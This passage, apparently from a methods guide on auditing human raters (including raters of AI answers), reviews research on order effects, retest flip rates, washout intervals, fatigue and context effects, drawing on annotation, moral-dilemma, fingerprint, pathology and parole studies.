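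Drift is harder to establish when raters see items in the same order. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels that 908 people gave to 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Tiredness, which belongs under "Repeating a judgment in a different rater state or context", could explain this.

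The evidence is weaker than one would expect from so many labels. Each tweet kept the same position for all 15 people who labelled it, so if slightly milder tweets happened to fall late in the batches, this would look like drift in every annotator's labels. The paper's standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but there were only 3,000 tweets. Accounting for this would widen the confidence intervals, perhaps enough to include zero drift. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have produced the slope, and that they cannot separate contrast, learning and fatigue because the annotators shared the same order.

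### The order of questions

Changing which question came first had a larger effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which annotators judged on separate screens whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The offensive label changed little, at 33.8% when it came first and 35.4% when it came second. Annotators who had already called a tweet offensive may have felt less need to condemn it again, although there was no similar drop in the offensive label when the hate speech question came first.

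The 7.3-point gap shrank to 1.4 points in a follow-up by Kern and colleagues with 917 annotators, whose labels Beck and colleagues later analysed for drift. Annotators found hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. In both experiments, different people saw each order, so the results measure only the net shift.

Some annotators in the follow-up answered one question for the whole batch before starting on the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when the offensiveness question came first and 54.4% when it came second. This difference could reflect time as well as question order, because the second question always came in the second half of the session. An auditor who wants to isolate question order should alternate the questions tweet by tweet.

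Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from each version. One version went tweet by tweet and asked about hate speech second. Classifiers trained on its hate speech labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on other tweets) of 68.1%, against 70.4% for the reverse order. The human labels also disagreed a good deal between the two versions, but without two groups who answered in the *same* order, we can't tell how much of that disagreement came from the order. Comparing two such groups would serve the same purpose as the baseline flip rate in a within-rater audit.

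The research on how question order affects overall scores concerns shoppers rather than raters of AI. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026) reviews studies in which customers tended to give higher overall ratings when they gave them before evaluating the details. Other work in the same review found that overall ratings match the answers to specific questions more closely when those questions come first. Neither order is clearly right, but a developer who wants verdicts to reflect stated criteria has a reason to ask about those criteria first. Developers who compare scores from different months should keep the order the same.

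### Moral dilemmas and professional philosophers

Order effects can be a problem for experts as well as for hurried crowd workers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested for them among professional philosophers, using dilemmas that many philosophers teach. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. Respondents rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

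Schwitzgebel reports that 54% of the philosophers gave the two cases the same rating when they saw Switch first, and 73% did when they saw Push first. The order also seemed to affect which principles they endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first supported the doctrine, but only 46% of those who saw Push first did. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that when two sets of dilemmas were ordered to shift opinion the same way, support was 70% with one ordering and 28% with the opposite one. Specialists in ethics did no better, at 62% and 29%.

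Horne and Livengood objected that people who answer after each case may learn something from the first that gives them good reason to judge the second differently. Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn anything new about such familiar cases in a few minutes. The objection is stronger for ordinary raters. An auditor can address it by varying the order across raters but letting each rater read the whole batch before giving any verdicts. All the raters then have the same information, so any remaining difference between the orders is harder to attribute to learning.

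The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tried to remove the effect. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This group took about twice as long as the rest.

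Of all respondents, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers showed about the same order effect as other academics, and reflection did not reduce it. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. Ethics specialists were, if anything, more affected than other philosophers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier order effect on endorsement of the double effect principle did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the principle after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first.

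The shift in verdicts on cases is the part of these results that has held up, and it is a reason for an audit to test expert raters rather than trust their credentials or their own reports of stability. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, states that later studies confirmed the order effects among philosophers. But the dilemmas are deliberately hard and have no agreed answer, so verdicts on questions such as whether a response contains a factual error may well be steadier.

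Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argued that order and wording effects are smaller than they sound. If 88% of people give an answer in one order and 66% in the other, she reasoned, there is a 22% chance that order decided a given person's verdict and a 78% chance that it didn't. Across the significant effects she surveyed, an average of about 80% of verdicts would have been the same either way.

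This is a useful way to read a between-rater result, but it gives a best case because it assumes that nobody would switch against the trend. If 30% of people would switch one way and 8% the other, the net shift would still be 22 points, but only 62% of verdicts would be unaffected.

The philosophers' data also show that carryover need not be symmetrical. In the 2015 study, seeing the other case first moved the rating of Switch from 3.2 to 4.2 on the seven-point scale, where higher is worse, but moved the rating of Push only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that, in general, verdicts shift only on actions that people normally find acceptable, and only straight after an action that they find unacceptable. If something similar holds for AI outputs, a borderline response might be rated worse straight after a plainly harmful one, while the harmful one is rated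 the same wherever it appears. An auditor should therefore look at the pairs separately before averaging them into a single carryover figure.

### Who speaks first in a debate

A debate's outcome can depend on speaking order even if the judge is unbiased, because the last speaker can make claims that nobody gets to answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses this last-mover advantage in a simplified mathematical model and concludes that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order changes the result substantially. The reasoning resembles the argument for counting flips. If a judge ends up 70% confident in a claim when one side speaks last and 50% confident when the other does, at least one of those confidence levels must be off by 10 points or more.

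There is little evidence on human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the final analysis covered 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of verdicts when right and 59% when wrong.

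In the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, these figures give an advantage of 0.45 for speaking first and only 0.08 for being right. That would be a serious finding for debate as an oversight method, but it rests on four stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. If the evidence happened to favour the culprit's accuser in the first two stories and the rival's accuser in the other two, the same figures would appear without any order effect. This is quite possible, because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers had most suspected as the rival in each story.

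Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations. An auditor could swap the two opening speeches, because they only present facts favourable to each side and don't interpret them. The other speeches would stay in place, since the rebuttals answer earlier ones. Any net shift would then show how much the first account of the case influences the verdict.

Debates with simultaneous turns allow a fuller test. In the set that Carro and colleagues built, neither speech in a round answers the other, and each of the 100 questions already has a version in each order. An auditor with such a set can randomly assign judges to versions and compare how often the same side wins when its speeches come first and when they come second.

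## Showing the same item to the same rater again

Flips in verdicts after a position swap or reordering mean little until the auditor knows how often the same raters flip when nothing has changed. She can measure this by showing them the same items again, unchanged, but researchers rarely do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

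### Setting up the repeat

How often raters change their verdicts depends largely on which items are repeated, because they almost never change them on obvious cases and often do on close ones. To estimate a baseline for a whole dataset, the auditor should draw the repeats from it at random. If she also wants to study a particular group, such as items on which raters disagreed, she should report it separately. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) did this in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, when they retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each. Most pairs were drawn at random, and others were pairs that the examiner had got wrong the first time.

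Repeats are easier to hide among many new items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people decided which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session of the second study contained 60 decisions: 46 on new pairs of patients, 12 on six pairs that came up twice in every session, and 2 attention checks. Raters who know that the test measures consistency may try to match their earlier verdicts, so the auditor should explain the test's purpose only afterwards. Ulery and colleagues did not tell the examiners that they were seeing the same prints again.

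The software should prevent raters from seeing or reopening their earlier verdicts. The auditor should also withhold feedback until after the second showing, since a rater who learns that his first verdict was unusual has a reason to change it. The instructions and background information should be the same both times.

She must also decide beforehand what counts as the same verdict. That is simple for a choice between two responses but harder for written judgments. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that compare pathologists' readings of glass slides with their readings of scanned slides. Two diagnoses of one slide can differ in wording or severity without changing the patient's treatment, so the review recommends defining agreement before the study begins.

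Some researchers also disguise the repeats. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same moral dilemmas a week apart and gave the characters new names, matched for gender, ethnicity and length. The new names probably didn't affect anyone's verdict, but any disguise changes the item, which this kind of audit is supposed to keep the same. Shuffling the order of the items is safer because it leaves each item intact, though it may add a little noise from neighbouring items.

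### How long to wait

A rater who remembers his first verdict can repeat it without judging the item again. Suppose raters who judge afresh would flip 30% of the time, but 40% of raters remember their first verdict and repeat it. Only the other 60% can flip, so the auditor will measure a baseline flip rate of 18%.

Most of the evidence on how long such memories last comes from medicine. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) had 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays without telling them that a memory test would follow. At least a day later (the median gap was 35 hours), the radiologists saw follow-up X-rays of six of the same patients and X-rays of six new ones. They said they remembered 50.0% of the repeated patients, but also 20.2% of the new ones. Recognition would probably be higher if the original images were shown again, but ten X-rays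 are also easier to remember than a full batch of ratings.

Bertram and colleagues cite a professional pathology guideline that recommends a washout interval of at least two weeks. They also cite an experiment by Campbell in which pathologists recalled 40% of 120 slides after two weeks and 31% after four. Doubling the wait therefore reduced recall by less than a quarter. Some of those memories may have been false, like many of the radiologists' memories.

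Raters can recognise an item without remembering their verdict on it. The radiologists claimed to remember 99 of the repeated patients, but could correctly give the pseudonym or place in the sequence for only 5. Fink and colleagues did not test whether memory changed anyone's diagnosis. An auditor can test this by mixing new items into the second session and asking raters at the end which items they had seen before. If flips are much rarer on recognised items, memory is probably lowering the baseline flip rate, although memorable items may also be easier to judge.

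Long intervals have the opposite problem, because a rater's views or standards may really change. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that compared different intervals, one ranging from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both studies, self-agreement fell as the interval grew. But fading memories and changing views would each produce that pattern, so we can't tell the right interval from the fall alone.

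The fingerprint data suggest that the exact length of the gap may matter less than expected. During their first test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice, with a median gap of 7 days. They repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether the print was good enough to identify someone. After seven months, they repeated 89.7%. About three quarters of the inconsistency found after seven months was already present after a week. But fingerprints look much alike, and a chatbot's answer about a divorce or a tax bill is easier to remember. For text, a gap of one or two weeks is a reasonable compromise, since more raters also drop out over longer gaps ("Sample size and cost").

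A third showing helps to separate wavering from a real change of mind. Suppose a rater remembers nothing and chooses response X with probability p every time. The chance that he flips between the first two showings is 2p(1 − p). The chance that he flips and then flips back is p(1 − p), exactly half as large. Because this holds for every value of p, it also holds for a group of raters with different values. If 100 raters flip and about 50 of them return to their first verdict, wavering can explain all the flips. If only 20 return, about 40 of the flips came from wavering and the other 60 raters seem to have settled on a new view. (Memory of the second verdict would also reduce the number who return, so the washout interval still matters.)

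Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round for a similar reason. In the first two rounds, about a week apart, 288 people rated six dilemmas in which one person could be sacrificed to save five. Between those rounds, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. A change of mind based on reasons ought to last, but people who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again in the third round, with odds about five times as high. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most reversals over a week on questions like these therefore look like wavering.

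### Measured flip rates

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, for a baseline flip rate of about 26%. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so raters would probably flip less often on a random sample.

Self-agreement was highest, at 80.5%, for deciding whether a phrase referred to something, and lowest, at 69.2%, for judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective. It was 74.4% for offensive language and 72.6% for deciding whether one sentence followed from another. The tasks are hard to compare directly because a worker guessing at random would agree with themselves half the time on the two tasks with two labels and a third of the time on the two with three.

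Two different workers agreed on 66.7% of labels and disagreed on about 33%. If all the workers had held the same views but answered repeated items as inconsistently as they did, they would still have disagreed about 26% of the time. Differences of opinion may therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement. A project manager who saw only the 33% figure might conclude that the workers had very different values.

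Experts may not be able to identify the unstable items by reading them. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers to label texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and the labels did not predict how consistently the workers had judged the texts. Fingerprint examiners' own difficulty ratings were a better guide. Examiners repeated 92% of their identifications on comparisons they had rated medium or easier, and 69% on those they had rated difficult. Asking raters how hard an item was adds very little work, so an auditor should do it at the first showing.

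The kidney experiments compared clear and contested cases within the same task. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, which analysed responses from 52 people over as many as ten sessions in two weeks, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer and three divided opinion. People chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the contested ones. In an earlier study with 19 people and simpler patient profiles, choices on the pairs meant to be contested were more stable, at 90% to 95%, but most of those pairs did not divide people much.

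Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as a patient's dependants, past crimes and years of life gained from the transplant. People were less stable on pairs where the two patients scored almost equally by their own weights, as one would expect if people change their answers mostly on close calls.

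Some of the change may have been a real shift in how people chose, not just random inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models were slightly less similar when the sessions were further apart. Many of the more stable people came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show whether these people had worked out what they thought or had grown tired and taken a shortcut.

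Boerstler and colleagues had fitted similar models separately to each person's sessions. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. But models of a simulated chooser that always followed fixed rules agreed on only about 88%. The method itself therefore produced more than half of the apparent inconsistency, so an auditor who compares fitted models needs the same kind of simulated baseline.

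In the fingerprint study, unlike most re-presentation audits, the correct answers were known. After seven months, examiners repeated about 90% of their conclusions on prints from the same finger and 86% on prints from different fingers. Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive". Ulery and colleagues also retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a match, and the examiners repeated 68 of those errors (30%). Showing the prints to the same examiner again would therefore have exposed 70% of the errors, but the rest would have looked like consistent verdicts. A second examiner would have caught an estimated 81%.

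There is little retest evidence for AI responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a retest in which ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called one "slightly better". This 15-point gap could easily be due to chance, because there were only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, though it makes sense that strong preferences would last longer. Some of the raters who didn't repeat their preference may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

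Existing datasets sometimes contain repeats by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, for cases where one person had scored the same exchange more than once. In the 44 cases they analysed, the two scores differed by an average of 35 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

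These 44 cases can't provide a baseline flip rate, because the researchers kept only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least that much in 20% of a wider set of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, but most of the inconsistent pairs did not contain identical exchanges.

They sorted the 44 cases by likely cause and attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. This is a reasonable reading of the examples, but it depends on the researchers' own view of which content could support an opinion, and nobody asked the raters.

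### Flips and departures from the usual answer

The kidney studies measured how often people chose their usual patient, while most of the other studies measured how often two verdicts differed. The first measure makes raters look steadier. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time departs from her usual choice only 14% of the time, but two of her choices will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

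An average of 86% across many people could mean fewer flips than if each person chose their usual answer 86% of the time. Suppose that 72% of people always choose the same patient and the other 28% choose each patient half the time. The average is still 86% (72% plus half of 28%), but only the second group ever flips, and it does so half the time, so only 14% of pairs of choices differ. In general, if people choose their usual answer a share s of the time on average, the flip rate lies roughly between 1 − s and 2s(1 − s).

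The share of usual answers also depends on the number of showings. A person who tossed a coin every time would choose her "usual" patient 66% of the time on average over six showings but 59% over twenty, because small samples are more lopsided. Her flip rate, the share of pairs of verdicts that differ, would average 50% however many showings there were. Auditors should therefore report the flip rate, even if they also report the share of usual answers.

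The table puts the results on that scale, with ranges where the published figures don't fix a single value.

| Study and items | Gap between showings | Pairs of verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues, contested texts | two weeks | 26% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, contested patients | up to two weeks | 12% to 24% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, clear patients | up to two weeks | 2% or less |
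| Keswani and colleagues, least stable pair | up to two weeks | 20% to 32% |
| Keswani and colleagues, most stable pair | up to two weeks | 6% to 11% |
| Ulery and colleagues, same finger | seven months | 10% |
| Ulery and colleagues, different fingers | seven months | 14% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, chatbot answers | three days | 32% |

The mix of items explains more of this variation than the time between showings does. The fingerprint examiners had the longest gap but changed their verdicts less often than most raters. In the kidney study, the same people changed their answers often on contested pairs and almost never on clear ones. A baseline borrowed from another study could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, so an auditor needs to measure one on her own items.

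### Separating time from layout

In both kidney studies, the software shuffled which patient appeared on the left and the order in which the features were listed. This made the repeats harder to recognise, but it also means that the flips can reflect changes in layout as well as the passage of time. Someone who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday may have wavered, or may favour whichever patient is on the left, or may give more weight to whichever features come first.

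Pathologists face the same problem when they compare microscopes with screens. Bertram and colleagues describe a design called the benchmark study, in which pathologists diagnose each slide twice through the microscope as well as on a screen. In one such study of round cell tumours, diagnoses on the screen matched those from the microscope 80.0% of the time. Two diagnoses by the same pathologist through the microscope matched only 82.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement was not due to the screen.

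An auditor of AI ratings can build in this comparison with a two-by-two design. She shows each item twice, either in the same layout or with the sides swapped, and either within one session or in a later one. That makes four conditions, and she assigns each rater's items to them at random. Suppose she finds these invented flip rates:

| | Same session | Later session |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout | 10% | 18% |
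| Sides swapped | 16% | 24% |

Swapping the sides adds 6 points in either column, and waiting adds 8 points in either row. The remaining 10% is wavering that occurs within a session even when nothing has changed. If she had run only the bottom-right condition, which is in effect what a study with disguised repeats does, she would have seen 24% and might have blamed all of it on changing opinions. Comparing that condition with the top-left one would have given her a difference of 14 points, but she wouldn't have known how much of it came from the swap.

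Real results will rarely be this tidy. Memory will probably affect the top-left condition most, because the rater sees an identical item again within the hour. If memory lowered the figure for that condition to 4%, the swap would seem to add 12 points within a session but only 6 after a wait. The later-session column would then give the better estimate of the layout effect, because memory has had time to fade in both of its conditions.

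Raters may be more practised or more bored in the second session. If all the same-session repeats took place in the first, that difference would look like an effect of waiting, so the auditor should put half of these repeats in each session. She should also show each item to a rater only twice, since every extra showing makes the item easier to recognise. This means using different items for each of the four conditions.

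The existing kidney data could show whether swapping the patients' sides changes the flip rate. The software chose the sides at random each time, so about half of the pairs of showings should have had the patients on the same sides, and the flip rates for those pairs could be compared with the rates for swapped pairs. The effect of feature order would be harder to isolate, because the eight features that Keswani and colleagues used have 40,320 possible orders, and two showings almost never had the same one.

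### Inattention

Flips might simply mean that raters weren't paying attention, a possibility Abercrombie and colleagues mention for their crowdworkers. The cause matters because a developer can replace careless raters, but careful raters will keep wavering on close calls.

Clear items can be used to estimate carelessness. If a rater clicks at random on 2% of showings, half of those clicks will land on the usual answer, so the rater will depart from it 1% of the time. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, raters departed from their usual answer on the clear pairs at most 1% of the time. Carelessness at the same rate would explain about 1 of the 12 to 14 percentage points of departure on the contested pairs. This estimate leaves out sessions in which people failed an attention check, which the researchers had already removed. It also assumes that people were equally careful with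 both kinds of pair, but someone who skims may still get the clear ones right.

Response times also suggest that carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistency. Careless choices should be quick, but people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one contested pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these choices and 9.1 seconds for the rest. People also rarely clicked the wrong button. The software asked them to confirm every choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

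The larger study, by Keswani and colleagues, also found that slower people were somewhat less stable. But among people who often changed their answers, those whose fitted models also changed from session to session answered faster than those whose models stayed the same. Some of this faster group may have been rushing.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the same objection by pointing out that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. A few bad annotators are therefore unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies. Good annotators could still have brief lapses, and one of the paper's own examples looks like a lapse. The same person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and the researchers suggest that the person hadn't read it carefully when giving the 47.

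Repeating items can also cause the inconsistency it is meant to measure. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that a retest lengthens the work, which gives raters more opportunity to become tired, distracted or careless. He proposes checking instead whether a rater's preferences are transitive. A rater who prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, and the check can detect this without showing any pair twice.

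Checking a rater's pairwise comparisons of three items for contradictions saves time, but it is a weak test when the rater must choose a winner each time. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers are contradictory, so a rater who chose at random would pass 75% of the time. If raters can also answer "equal", Amidei calculates that random answers would pass 48% of the time, which makes it easier to tell good raters from bad ones. For forced choices, repeating a small number of items works better, and a few of them should be clear enough that a changed answer is probably a lapse.

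## Repeating a judgment in a different rater state or context

An auditor can vary the rater's state, such as tiredness or hurry, or the context, which is everything around the item, such as the light in the room or what someone has told the rater about the item. To audit either one, the auditor shows the same items to the same rater again under different conditions and compares how often the verdicts flip with the baseline flip rate.

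Context is harder to vary fairly than state, because some of it is evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people judging an AI model's answers that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". This was true, since the model answered 75% of the questions in their first study correctly. A rater who can't assess an answer herself has good reason to lean towards accepting it once she knows this, so changing her verdict would not be a fault. An auditor can treat context as irrelevant only if it has no bearing on the item's quality, or if raters have instructions to ignore it.

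An auditor can vary state and context in three ways: by using differences already in the logs, by randomising when raters see each item, or by putting raters in a different state or context.

### Natural variation in logs

Most rating software records when each rater gave each verdict, so an auditor can look for signs of tiredness without collecting new data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for them in three annotators' work by measuring runs of identical labels, on the theory that tired annotators tend to repeat the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Agreement also fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs were most common.

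Tiredness would explain longer runs of the same label late in a session, but so would a change in the texts. If three labels are equally common and the texts come in random order, even an alert annotator will produce runs averaging 1.5 texts. If one label is correct for 60% of the later texts and each of the others for 20%, the average rises to 1.8.

Logs can also reveal a change unrelated to tiredness. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, and one labelled 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator wasn't drifting as the work went on. Something differed between the days the annotator labelled the two batches, but the logs can't show what. The random order of the items limited the resulting bias, because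 stricter labelling on one day affects every kind of item about equally.

Raters should know from the start that the software records their timing and that researchers may analyse it. They don't need a debriefing about deception, because nobody has misled them. But a manager who wants to use the results to decide whom to pay or dismiss should ask them for separate consent.

### Parole judges and the order of cases

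The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another wore the judges down, so they chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

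But nobody had randomised the order of the cases. Two critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues had argued that the order depended mainly on when lawyers arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next case was. They replied to the critics that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. However, Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

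Glöckner also described a problem that would occur even if the cases came in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave more of the favourable ones until afterwards. Glöckner calculated that with five minutes left, a judge could finish only 12% of favourable cases but 46% of unfavourable ones. Since about 36% of all requests succeeded, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would succeed. In his simulations, an unbiased judge produced a decline much like the real one. This explanation assumes that judges can guess roughly how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues doubt.

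Newer data suggest a smaller effect. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues collected 804 more rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. They found that prisoners heard early and late were similar on measured characteristics, and that legal representation did not explain the decline. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were managing their time in this way. Officials told them the prison service had set the order at random, which differs from the earlier account that it depended on when lawyers arrived.

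Some decline within sessions is probably real, but the fall to almost zero looks exaggerated. Even if the case order was effectively random, the records can't separate tiredness from hunger or mood. They also contain only one ruling per case, so they can't show whether the same case would get a different ruling at another time.

Auditors of AI raters can avoid most of this dispute because they control the queue. Given Glöckner's simulation, they should still end each session after a fixed number of items, because if sessions end after a fixed time, items that take longer to judge will be missing from the late positions.

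### Randomising when raters see an item

If software randomizes the order of items separately for each rater, the early and late items will be equally good on average. Any difference in verdicts beyond chance must then come from the position. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* showed that a single random order for everyone isn't enough.

Randomisation shows that position matters but not why. A rater's hundredth verdict may differ from the first because the rater is tired, has learned the task, or both. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. Fifteen pairs are too few to exhaust most people, so practice is a likelier explanation for the speed-up than fatigue.

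This method places little burden on raters. The auditor can state in the consent form that items come in random order and that some may appear more than once. If she hides which items are repeats, she should explain why at the end.

### Inducing a state or changing the context

To learn whether time pressure itself changes verdicts, the auditor has to impose it on randomly chosen raters or items. She should also check that the pressure had the intended effect. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people slightly less accurate and worse at deciding when to follow AI advice. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% more time on the first decision, so an auditor who raised the stakes to hurry raters would have slowed them down instead.

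Time pressure may change raters' judgments without making them feel less confident. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people assessed pathology images with AI advice, half the time under time pressure. Their reliance on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 without pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The difference in reliance is small, but it suggests that asking raters how confident they are is a poor way to tell whether time pressure has affected them.

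Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the context of a labelling task for 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. They randomised whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a suggestion had to type in the correct value, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

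Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus meaningfully changed how people judged the other seven suggestions. This is mildly reassuring evidence that first impressions don't sway later judgments, but participants had to spot the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no new reason to distrust the AI.

People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in a correction, so they let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The same effect could easily occur in AI rating if, for example, raters must write an explanation when they mark a response as unsafe but not when they pass it. An auditor can test for this by removing the extra step for a random half of the items.

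Participants who distrusted AI were also more accurate than those who liked it. The experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, so this is a difference between raters, not an effect of context. The experiment also had no condition without suggestions, so its results can't be used to measure how much the suggestions themselves changed verdicts. Each person judged each table only once, so there are no repeat verdicts from which to count flips.

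In *Bringing light to the reading room* (Joyce, Kassar and colleagues, 2026), four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding in 42 head scans in a brightly lit room, then read the same scans more than six months later in the dim light that guidelines recommend. Accuracy was 97.6% in bright light and 98.8% in dim light, which works out to four and two errors in 168 readings each. Because every verdict was either "bleeding" or "no bleeding", between 2 and 6 of the 168 verdicts (1% to 4%) must have changed, depending on how many errors the two sessions shared.

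That is a very low flip rate, but the researchers chose bleeding because it is a relatively objective finding, and subtler findings might be more sensitive to light. All four readers read in bright light first, so any effect of lighting can't be separated from the effects of practice and the passage of time. Having two of them start in the dim room would have helped to separate these effects. With so few readers, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 8 points worse in bright light to 6 points better.

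### Fingerprint examiners and a misleading story

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested whether context could change fingerprint examiners' earlier verdicts. For each of five examiners, who averaged 17 years' experience, they retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each examiner the pair they had judged before and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched when investigating the Madrid train bombing. The examiners were told to ignore this story and judge only the prints.

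Four of the five changed their verdict. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

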